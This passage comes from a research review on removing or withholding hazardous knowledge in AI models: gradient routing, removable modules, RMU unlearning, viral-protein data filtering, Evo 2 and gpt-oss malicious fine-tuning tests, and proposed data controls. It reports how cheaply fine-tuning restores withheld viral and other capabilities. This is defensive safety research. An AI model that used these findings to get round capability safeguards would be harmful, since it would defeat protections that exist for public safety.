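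They did not teach the model a benign subject after the deletion, so how well it can still learn is unknown. There is no obvious reason it would be hard to teach in general, because the remaining network is an ordinary one that was never trained to resist learning. Harmless biology might be harder to teach, since the deleted weights would have held much of the background knowledge that makes it easy to learn.

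### One model with several removable modules

A single training run could in principle give a developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the skill for everyone else. SGTM's usual settings do not achieve this, because so few weights could learn from the labelled biology data that, even before the deletion, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Reserving more weights for biology and letting the biology data change some of the shared weights reduced this gap to 30%. However, the deletion then removed less biology, leaving the model with as much as an ordinary one trained with 88% less computation, instead of 99% less.

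Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this purpose, which they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network, alongside a large core that is always active. The output of a layer is

$$h_{out} = E_1(h_{in}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{in})$$

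where $h_{in}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both take part. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared weights learn from it only some of the time. Raising that proportion makes the complete model better at virology and the separation less clean. On general text, the shared weights always learn, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes on so that the core gets used to its presence.

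The main test used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data had 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of these subjects. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data with the subject filtered out, and with the module on, it did about as well as a model trained on the subject. Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, which took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and turning on all four at once did not make the model worse at any of the subjects.

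A simpler method did almost as well. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it and then adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each special subject. The adapters matched GRAM when only one was on but interfered with each other when combined. They also depended on good labels. When half of the training data had no label, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM performed as well on the subjects that should be missing as a model given 60% of ordinary training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and adapters, so absorption again made a large difference.

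Training an adapter on about 40 million tokens on a subject, or 0.25% of the amount of general text, gave a model that had never been trained on that subject roughly the ability of a model that had. This is encouraging for keeping models able to learn, but it also means that leaving a module out does not by itself make the skill hard to add for someone with the right data.

Roland and colleagues tested resistance to relearning with much less data, fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from a missing subject, roughly an eightieth of what an ordinary model had seen on it. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. The researchers expect that more data or computation would bring back part of the ability even in a filtered model.

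They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared the versions that kept only virology. The larger these models were, the further they fell behind an ordinary model on the subjects they lacked, but they stayed close to it on general text and virology. GRAM's results were similar to those of filtering at every size. The researchers suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, which they keep when a module is removed, while larger models gain more from details of the subject that general text cannot supply. This supports the expectation that specialised facts are easier to withhold than general skill, because a module can hold only what the rest of the network has not learned from other sources.

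Resistance to fine-tuning also grew with model size, partly because of the design of the test. Every model was fine-tuned on half a million tokens, but the larger models had been trained on more data, so their fine-tuning data was a smaller fraction of their training data. The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion weights also come from single runs. In the largest model, GRAM's performance on virology was unexpectedly high, which the researchers attribute to unsuitable training settings. They marked their guess at the correct value with a dotted line on the graph.

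All of these results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Roland and colleagues also did not test what happens when a developer turns the model into a chatbot, which could weaken the separation. Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules, because anyone with the complete set of weights also has those modules.

### What RMU does to neighbouring subjects

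No method can cleanly delete something that the rest of the network also depends on. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a skill may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing may reduce the damage. The scale of the problem is clearest in ordinary unlearning, which starts with a finished model that was trained without any attempt to keep subjects separate.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes how a model represents dangerous text. In simplified form, its loss is

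$$L = \big\| a(x_{forget}) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha \, \big\| a(x_{retain}) - a_0(x_{retain}) \big\|^2$$

$a(x)$ is the model's internal activity at one layer when it processes the text $x$, and $a_0(x)$ is the original model's activity there. The first term pushes activity on text from the forget domain towards a random direction $u$, and the length $c$ makes that activity unusually strong, so later layers can make little use of it. The second term keeps activity on harmless text as it was, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

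Li and colleagues applied the method to biology and cybersecurity together and tested the models on four MMLU subjects, two broad and two close to the dangerous material. The table gives scores in percent for an early version of the method, then called CUT, on models with 7 and 34 billion weights.

| Subject | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
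| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU's virology questions, which cover introductory material. College biology hardly changed in the smaller model. The larger one lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, so the damage spread beyond the nearest subject. Many of the virology questions contain errors, but the errors were the same before and after, so they cannot explain a fall of almost 30 points. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for the finished version of RMU, which they say "unlearns too much".

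The choice of harmless text helps explain why. The researchers had collected papers on general biology and material on ordinary computing for the second term to protect. This text covered the knowledge most in need of protection, but it was so similar to the forget domain that it partly retaught the model what the first term was removing. RMU worked better when the harmless text was quite different from the forget domain, so they used general Wikipedia articles, which gave the method little information about where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins.

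### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning one subject does more harm to another when the two share more of a network's internal structure. Earlier studies gave only indirect evidence, because they varied the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead, keeping the data and methods the same.

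The researchers trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia text, applying SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They wanted SGTM only to separate biology from the other subjects, so they did not delete the reserved weights afterwards.

To check that it had, they ran sample passages from two subjects through each model and averaged the final layer's activity over each passage. Each passage then becomes a point in a many-dimensional space, and each subject becomes a cloud of points. One of their three measures compares the spread of points within each cloud with the distance between the clouds. If the clouds are wide and close together, the subjects are entangled. All three measures showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM rose, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%.

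Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization, and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at biology text while training it on other text. Weight divergence regularization trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the damage when each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

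| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects, most entangled model compared with most separated | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error | More in entangled models, with overlapping margins of error |
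| RMU | About 4 times as much, but very small in every model | No clear pattern |

The damage was greatest in the subjects closest to biology. The unlearning methods trained on biology and on unrelated text, so nothing protected neighboring subjects, much as nothing had protected virology in the WMDP experiment. Separation clearly reduced this damage under only one of the three methods. A developer who wants to block one branch of a science and keep a neighboring one therefore has weaker support than the headline figure of four suggests.

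Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot change entanglement alone. SGTM alters the whole course of training and may change other properties of the model. Where knowledge is stored is an obvious candidate, because SGTM also gathers biology into a few reserved weights, and knowledge in one place might be easier to remove however much it overlaps with other knowledge. Medicine, chemistry and earth science also moved away from the unrelated subjects, though only a quarter to a third as far as biology did, probably because articles on them contain some biology.

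A rise of 0.4 in the loss may also not mean the same amount of forgetting in every model, because the most separated models here may have started with less knowledge of biology. In the earlier work, SGTM models with the same reserved weights and full masking learned biology poorly even before any deletion. Wybitul and colleagues measured each change from the model's own starting point, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the problem.

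Despite these reservations, the result is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage. But it only concerns how cleanly unlearning removes a subject. Nobody has used these models to test whether separation makes biology slower to relearn, or whether it leaves other subjects easier to teach.

### Protecting the closest benign knowledge

More recent work tries to measure and prevent harm to the benign knowledge nearest to the forget domain. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of questions and answers on 68 subjects, such as encryption and social engineering. Each pair covers one harmful and one benign use of the same subject. They trained models on both halves, applied an unlearning method to the harmful half, and had another model rate the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness from 0 to 1. They call the helpfulness score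 minus the harmfulness score contextual separation. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model.

| Treatment | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Training to refuse the harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
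| Training on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the harmful answers, made the model safe mainly by destroying its useful abilities too. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods, but it achieved only 50% of the separation found in a model never trained on the harmful half of the training data. In the Qwen family, RMU's score rose with model size, from 0.26 at 3 billion weights to 0.53 at 32 billion. Which subjects separated well depended more on the model than on the method. For example, automation was among the easiest subjects to separate for most methods on one model and among the hardest on another.

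The scores measure how a model answers, not what it could do after fine-tuning. One language model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the benign ones, so the unlearning methods may have relied on differences in style. Kale and Harris also left out the most serious harms, such as bioterrorism.

*ConceptGuard* supplied the benign questions for a method that aims to protect close knowledge by geometry. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, first records a model's internal activity on benign questions close to the dangerous subject and finds the main directions in which it varies. The method then allows only changes to the weights that have no effect along those directions. If the columns of $V$ are the benign directions, it replaces each change $\Delta W$ with

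$$\Delta W \, (I - V V^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose the benign activity is (1, 0) and the dangerous activity is (0.8, 0.6). The matrix in brackets sets the first number to zero, so the change has nothing to act on in the benign case and only (0, 0.6) in the dangerous one. If the dangerous activity were (0.99, 0.14), the change could act only on (0, 0.14). The protection is exact for the directions in $V$, but the more closely the two uses overlap, the less the method can do to the dangerous one.

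In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the benign questions accounted for 8% of the available directions on average, so there seemed to be plenty of room left. On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the method cut the share of harmful questions that the model answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every benign one. But its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it had kept almost all of the knowledge. The benign result also shows only that the model did not refuse those questions, not that its answers were right.

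Where the method did remove knowledge, it also damaged general knowledge. IBM's Granite-4.2-3B dropped from 38.4% to 28.1% on the WMDP questions and from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing. It had no useful effect on a model that hardly ever refused to begin with. The paper reports that the Qwen model did not relearn during 100 steps of fine-tuning, but its score had fallen so little that there was almost nothing to recover.

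Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes adding a special marker to dangerous passages in the training data instead of removing them. Later training teaches the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The paper reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the dangerous subject, presumably because they need that knowledge to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's experiments on refusal gave mixed evidence on this point. Marking could help a company that controls access to its model, but it doesn't protect an open-weight model against relearning, because the skill is still in the weights.

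## Evidence from biology

Most of the experiments described so far used a stand-in for a dangerous subject, such as Spanish, medicine or Wikipedia's biology articles. Models that work directly with biological sequences allow a closer test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and biologists write it as a string with one letter for each amino acid. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, much as a chatbot trains on text. It can then help predict how a protein folds or what a mutation will do to it.

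Viral proteins are the obvious thing to leave out of the training data, because a model that performs well on them could help someone design a more dangerous virus. They are also easy to find, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. A developer therefore doesn't have to rely on a classifier, which would miss some documents and wrongly flag others.

The most complete evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues. They trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data, compared the models' abilities, and measured how hard it was to teach the filtered models the missing material afterwards. Specialised biological models are a convenient test and also a practical concern, because developers usually publish the weights and many people can retrain models this small.

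### Four filters and three tasks

Maiwald and colleagues trained their own versions of ESM-2, a popular family of protein models from Meta, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers compared unfiltered data with data passed through four progressively stricter filters, each of which removed everything the previous one did.

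| Filter | Proteins removed | Share of sequences removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77 |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88 |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells) | 0.26 |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11 |

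They trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the unfiltered data and the two broadest filters, tiers 0 and 1.

The first of the three tasks is masked language modelling, which is also how the models are trained. The researchers hide one amino acid in a protein, ask the model to predict it from the rest, and repeat this for every position. The loss, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right amino acid. A model that gave all 20 amino acids equal probability would have a loss of about 3 nats.

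The second task is predicting the effects of mutations. If a mutation replaces amino acid $a$ with $b$, the model's score for it is

$$s = \log p(b) - \log p(a)$$

where both probabilities come from the model when that position is hidden. Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4, one replacement 0.1 and another 0.01 (invented figures). The scores are −1.4 and −3.7, so the model predicts that the second replacement does more harm to the protein. The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 217 published experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. They report the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

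In the third task, the researchers tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to find pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch once the protein has folded.

None of these tasks measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues call their scores proxies and say that no benchmark converts a change in any of them into a change in biological risk.

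### What the models lost

The table shows how much worse the models became on viral proteins when the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data (tier 1).

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation-effect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

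The changes in correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models' loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size. The largest filtered model assigned about 16% less probability to the correct amino acid on viral proteins than its unfiltered counterpart did, while the difference on other proteins was below 1%. At 3 billion parameters, the precision of contact prediction fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

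The damage grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more from the viral data. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on non-viral proteins. Rathi and Radford's medical filter and GRAM's missing modules also had a larger effect in larger models. The trend is encouraging for developers because larger models might have been better at working out the missing subject from everything else they knew.

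The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each combination of size and filter, so some of the difference between sizes may be chance. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. The gap on viral proteins was still widening when they stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more.

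The 3-billion-parameter model learned some of what it knew about viral proteins from non-viral proteins that resemble them. When the filter removed these as well (tier 0), the model's loss on viral proteins rose by a further 0.086 nats, about 1.5 times the increase from removing the viral proteins themselves. Removing the similar proteins did little harm to the model's predictions for non-viral proteins in general, but it meant the filter removed more than five times as many sequences in total.

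The two largest models lost more of their ability to predict how mutations affect a viral protein's function (its "fitness") than of their ability to predict how mutations affect its stability (whether it keeps its shape). A plausible reason is that the physics of folding is the same in every organism, so a model can learn about stability from any protein, whereas what makes a virus thrive is more specific to viruses. However, the fitness and stability experiments covered different proteins, and the main viral set included only six stability experiments.

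### An uneven effect

Averages over all viruses hide large differences between groups. In the 650-million-parameter model, 82% of the total rise in loss came from viruses that infect humans but are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Loss on these viruses rose by 0.361 nats, compared with 0.070 for viruses on those lists, excluding one that the researchers tested separately.

Among viral families with enough test sequences to judge, a single family accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in the 3-billion-parameter model. The same family supplied six of the 31 viral mutation experiments, and the average correlation in those six fell by 0.342. The average fall across all 31 experiments was 0.124, but without that family it was about 0.07. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that prediction of mutation effects got worse.

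The unfiltered models predicted this family best, and in general the larger models lost more on families they would otherwise have predicted well. Filtering cannot remove much skill with a family if the model would have learned little about it anyway. ESM-2 is worse at viral proteins than other protein models, so the small losses on other families may reflect this weakness more than how easily skill with those viruses can be separated from other skills. The researchers tested only this design and do not know how far their results apply to others.

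The narrower filters give the best evidence that a developer can limit what a model learns about some viruses without affecting what it learns about others. At 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, from the training data mainly harmed predictions for the removed families. Predictions for the remaining viruses barely changed, except in some families with too few test sequences for reliable estimates. A developer could therefore remove human viruses and keep most of what a model learns about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which many laboratories study for harmless reasons.

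At this size, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and raised viral loss 1.6 times as much on average (0.161 nats versus 0.102).

The benign skills closest to the blocked one involve the same viruses, and no choice of tier protects them. University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes using ESM-2 to find where mutations are likely to accumulate in the spike protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, from a single sequence and a reference. This could help public health teams early in an outbreak, when they have little data. A filter that makes a model worse at predicting the mutations of human viruses also makes it less useful to these teams.

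### The price of putting it back

Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored the filtered models' performance by fine-tuning them on the viral sequences that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive case, language modelling at 3 billion parameters, took between $47 and $79 of processor time. The fine-tuning data was less than 0.5% of the pretraining tokens. Average performance recovered, but correlations on some individual mutation experiments remained up to 0.136 lower than the unfiltered models'.

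Restoring a larger model cost more, with the cost rising three to six times between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned faster from each batch of data but needed to improve more. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising roughly in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost around $8,000, still very little compared with the cost of training one.

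These costs do not include finding and preparing suitable sequences. The researchers think this omission is reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is already public. They tested only one fine-tuning method and say cheaper ways to restore the skill may exist, so $79 is not a lower bound.

By the time relearning had restored the 650-million-parameter models' performance on viral proteins, their loss on other proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. This increase is larger than the one the filter caused, but far too small to deter anyone from retraining the models.

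### Learning about viruses from permitted data

A developer who withholds viral data also needs to know what a filtered model can learn about viruses from data that nobody would restrict. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with the 3-billion-parameter models and the tier 0 filter. They fine-tuned each model three times on laboratory measurements of mutations from 122 experiments on non-viral proteins, then tested it on 18 viral experiments. The table gives average correlations on the viral tests. The unfiltered model's scores are calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

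| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on non-viral experiments | After fine-tuning on non-viral and viral experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.141 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Unfiltered | 0.257 | 0.305 | 0.299 |
| Gap | 0.116 | 0.091 | 0.063 |

The filtered model initially scored 0.116 below the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on non-viral data raised its score by 0.073, which is 63% of that gap. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap narrowed by only about a fifth, to 0.091.

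Both ways of counting are correct, but they measure different things. Without any viral data, the filtered model can get more than halfway to what an ordinary model does straight from pretraining. The unfiltered model would still be the better choice for anyone who wants the best viral predictions available, because the permitted data did not replace what the filter removed. The first measure matters for judging risk if an ordinary model's ability is already worrying, and the second matters if danger begins only at a higher level.

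A second set of 16 viral experiments, on proteins unrelated to any in the fine-tuning data, gave a weaker version of the same result. Fine-tuning on non-viral data closed 33% of the original distance, and the gap between the two models given the same training shrank from 0.154 to 0.123.

The improvement probably has two sources. The non-viral measurements may teach the model general facts about mutations that also hold in viruses. They may also teach it to apply what it already knows to this task, as a little training on mathematics brings out reasoning that a language model could already do. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Either way, a biologist who fine-tuned a filtered model for harmless work would unintentionally undo part of the filter.

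The same experiment includes one of the few direct tests of whether a model can still learn other skills. The filtered model improved on non-viral experiments that it had not trained on. After fine-tuning on the mixed data, it finished within 0.010 of the unfiltered model on those experiments, so filtering out viruses had not made it noticeably harder to teach about other proteins.

The researchers gave the same training to a third model, a filtered one that had already relearned the missing viral sequences. After training on the mixed data, it scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on the viral tests. The relearning, which took little compute, had therefore restored the model's ability to learn more about viruses as well as its scores.

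### ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers of biological models were using this safeguard before anyone had measured how long it lasts. ESM3-open, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can design proteins as well as assess them. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. As in the ESM-2 experiments, the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting them in other proteins.

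Evo 2 is an AI model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. According to a comparison table from NVIDIA, which helped build the model, the training data included bacteriophages but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the domain that includes humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and at making predictions about them. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when prompted for the excluded viruses.

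Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion of human-infecting viruses from Evo 2's training data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on genomes of these viruses, and a control copy on genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They withheld some details of their methods and did not publish their code, to avoid helping anyone repeat the work for harm.

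The researchers first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so a model guessing at random would score about 4. On viruses that none of the models had seen, the median was 3.83 for the original Evo 2, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model fine-tuned on human viruses. With only 12 viruses in the test, the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The fine-tuned model did much better on the viruses it was trained on, scoring 2.16, but a model can achieve that partly by memorising them.

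Another test measured how well the models could identify mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, using a virus missing from all of the training data. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and a tool built specifically for this task scored 0.8.

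Fine-tuning therefore restored only part of the excluded ability, and only weakly. For this task, someone with bad intentions would do better with the specialised tool. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have reduced its performance, and they did not test whether it could write viral genomes. No public version of Evo 2 was trained on all the data, so the fraction of the lost ability that returned is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues could measure this fraction for protein models because they had trained the unfiltered versions themselves.

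Other evidence on DNA models is also mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases, such as between closely related species. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse these models but doesn't stop them.

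### Chatbots and the gpt-oss study

General-purpose language models raise a different biological concern. They can explain methods, plan work and find papers, though they don't work with sequences the way ESM-2 or Evo 2 does. A filter on protein data would not affect these abilities, and even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models could use facts from a prompt.

In a worst-case study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the company's researchers imitated a well-equipped attacker, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises in breaking into computer systems, in an environment where it could write and run code.

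OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for models above a threshold called "High". The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time that was below this threshold in both subjects. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model had not reached High in either subject.

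The second comparison was with open-weight models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that its release might slightly, but not substantially, advance what open models could do in biology, which was one reason it decided to publish the weights.

This is a much more demanding pre-release test than checking whether a model refuses harmful questions, because it measures what the model could be made to do. It is weaker evidence about whether biology can be separated from other skills. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biological knowledge but did not compare the model with an unfiltered one, so the low scores could reflect either the filter or the model's limits. Web access could also have supplied some of the missing facts. The results were reassuring only relative to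 the other models of August 2025, and a release that adds little to the models already available can still be dangerous if those models are dangerous.

If models improved at virology automatically as they got better at everything else, leaving some biology papers out of their training data would achieve less with each generation. There is little evidence on whether they do. In the tests that Li and colleagues ran before unlearning, a model with 34 billion weights beat one with 7 billion by 23 points in college biology but by only 4 points in virology. However, so many of the virology questions contain errors that a better model could hardly score much higher, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that virology depends more on specialised facts.

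SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 on questions ranging from general biology to practical laboratory problems. It was concerned that the models could help experts plan sophisticated projects, because they had strong high-level reasoning and "blind spots on dual-use topics" (apparently gaps in their safeguards). The assessment covered particular models at one time, so it doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that some of the biological risk lies in general reasoning, which no biology filter would remove.

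### Controlling the data instead

If anyone with the right data can restore a filtered model for less than $100, it may be better to protect the data than the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting the data by law. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The paper shares authors with the Evo 2 and protein studies, and Maiwald worked on all three.

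| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who uses it |
| 2 | Worrying properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Worrying properties of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
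| 4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use patient records this way in England and elsewhere. For the most hazardous data, the rules would also forbid removing the weights of any model trained on it from the environment, since the weights would contain much of what the model had learned from the data.

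An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, subject to review, and would have a guaranteed timetable and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives. They accept that the system would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

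The scheme assumes that a model needs data on a kind of virus to perform well on tasks involving it. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the scheme if models generalised well from other data. The protein results mostly support the assumption. Predictions got worse mainly for the families missing from the training data, and the large filtered models did not make up for this by learning from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues call this encouraging for data controls.

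The fit is weaker in two places. The levels place most weight on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what viruses and their mutations do, because sequences alone may not reveal this. In the transfer experiment, measurements from non-viral proteins alone gave the filtered model about three-quarters of the improvement it got from non-viral and viral measurements together (0.073 out of 0.095). The viral measurements came from only 13 experiments, so a larger collection might have added much more. Still, unrestricted measurements may provide some of the benefit of restricted ones.

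The larger difficulty is that the proposal covers only newly created data, while the sequences used to restore the protein models and those used by Black and colleagues are already public. No rule of this kind could have prevented either experiment. Controls on new data could still matter greatly for abilities that models cannot learn from today's public data, particularly if those abilities depend on measurements that only a few well-equipped laboratories can make. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then publish biological models with less worry, because outsiders would lack the data to retrain them for harm.

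## Evidence from cybersecurity

Blocking one skill while keeping related ones is harder in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer can find viral proteins by looking up which organism each one comes from, but no database separates programs and technical writing that help attackers from those that help everyone else. Much of what an attacker has to know is also ordinary programming. An early hint of this difficulty was that RMU also damaged models' knowledge of ordinary computer security.

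### What attack and defence have in common

To find a security flaw, a person has to understand what a program should do and then find a case in which it does something else. They then reproduce the fault to confirm it and trace its cause. These steps are the same whether the person wants to repair the program or break into it. The work differs only afterwards, when a defender changes the code and checks that the fault has gone, while an attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow. Defenders also use working exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and whether a repair has closed it.

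Regulators face the same overlap. Export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software but only restrict exports of AI tools that look for vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft may treat these tools less strictly because defenders also need them.

An attack usually takes many steps in a row, so its success depends heavily on general reliability. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model completes step $i$, and a failure at any step ends the attempt, the probability of success over $n$ steps is

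$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed (all figures here are invented). A model that completes each step 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts, and one that completes each step 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. This small gain in reliability more than doubles the success rate, and a model could make that gain by practising ordinary programming. Real steps are not independent, because a model can notice a failure and try another way, but such persistence is also a general skill.

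The formula also shows how a filter could work. If one of the 20 steps needs specialised knowledge that the model lacks, and the model gets past that step only 10% of the time, its overall success rate falls from 82% to 8%. The filter's effect therefore depends largely on whether attacks contain a step that a model cannot complete with general skill alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported how well the model could hack with and without a filter on its training data. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training that follows pretraining), including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The company promised to publish the weights by November 4.

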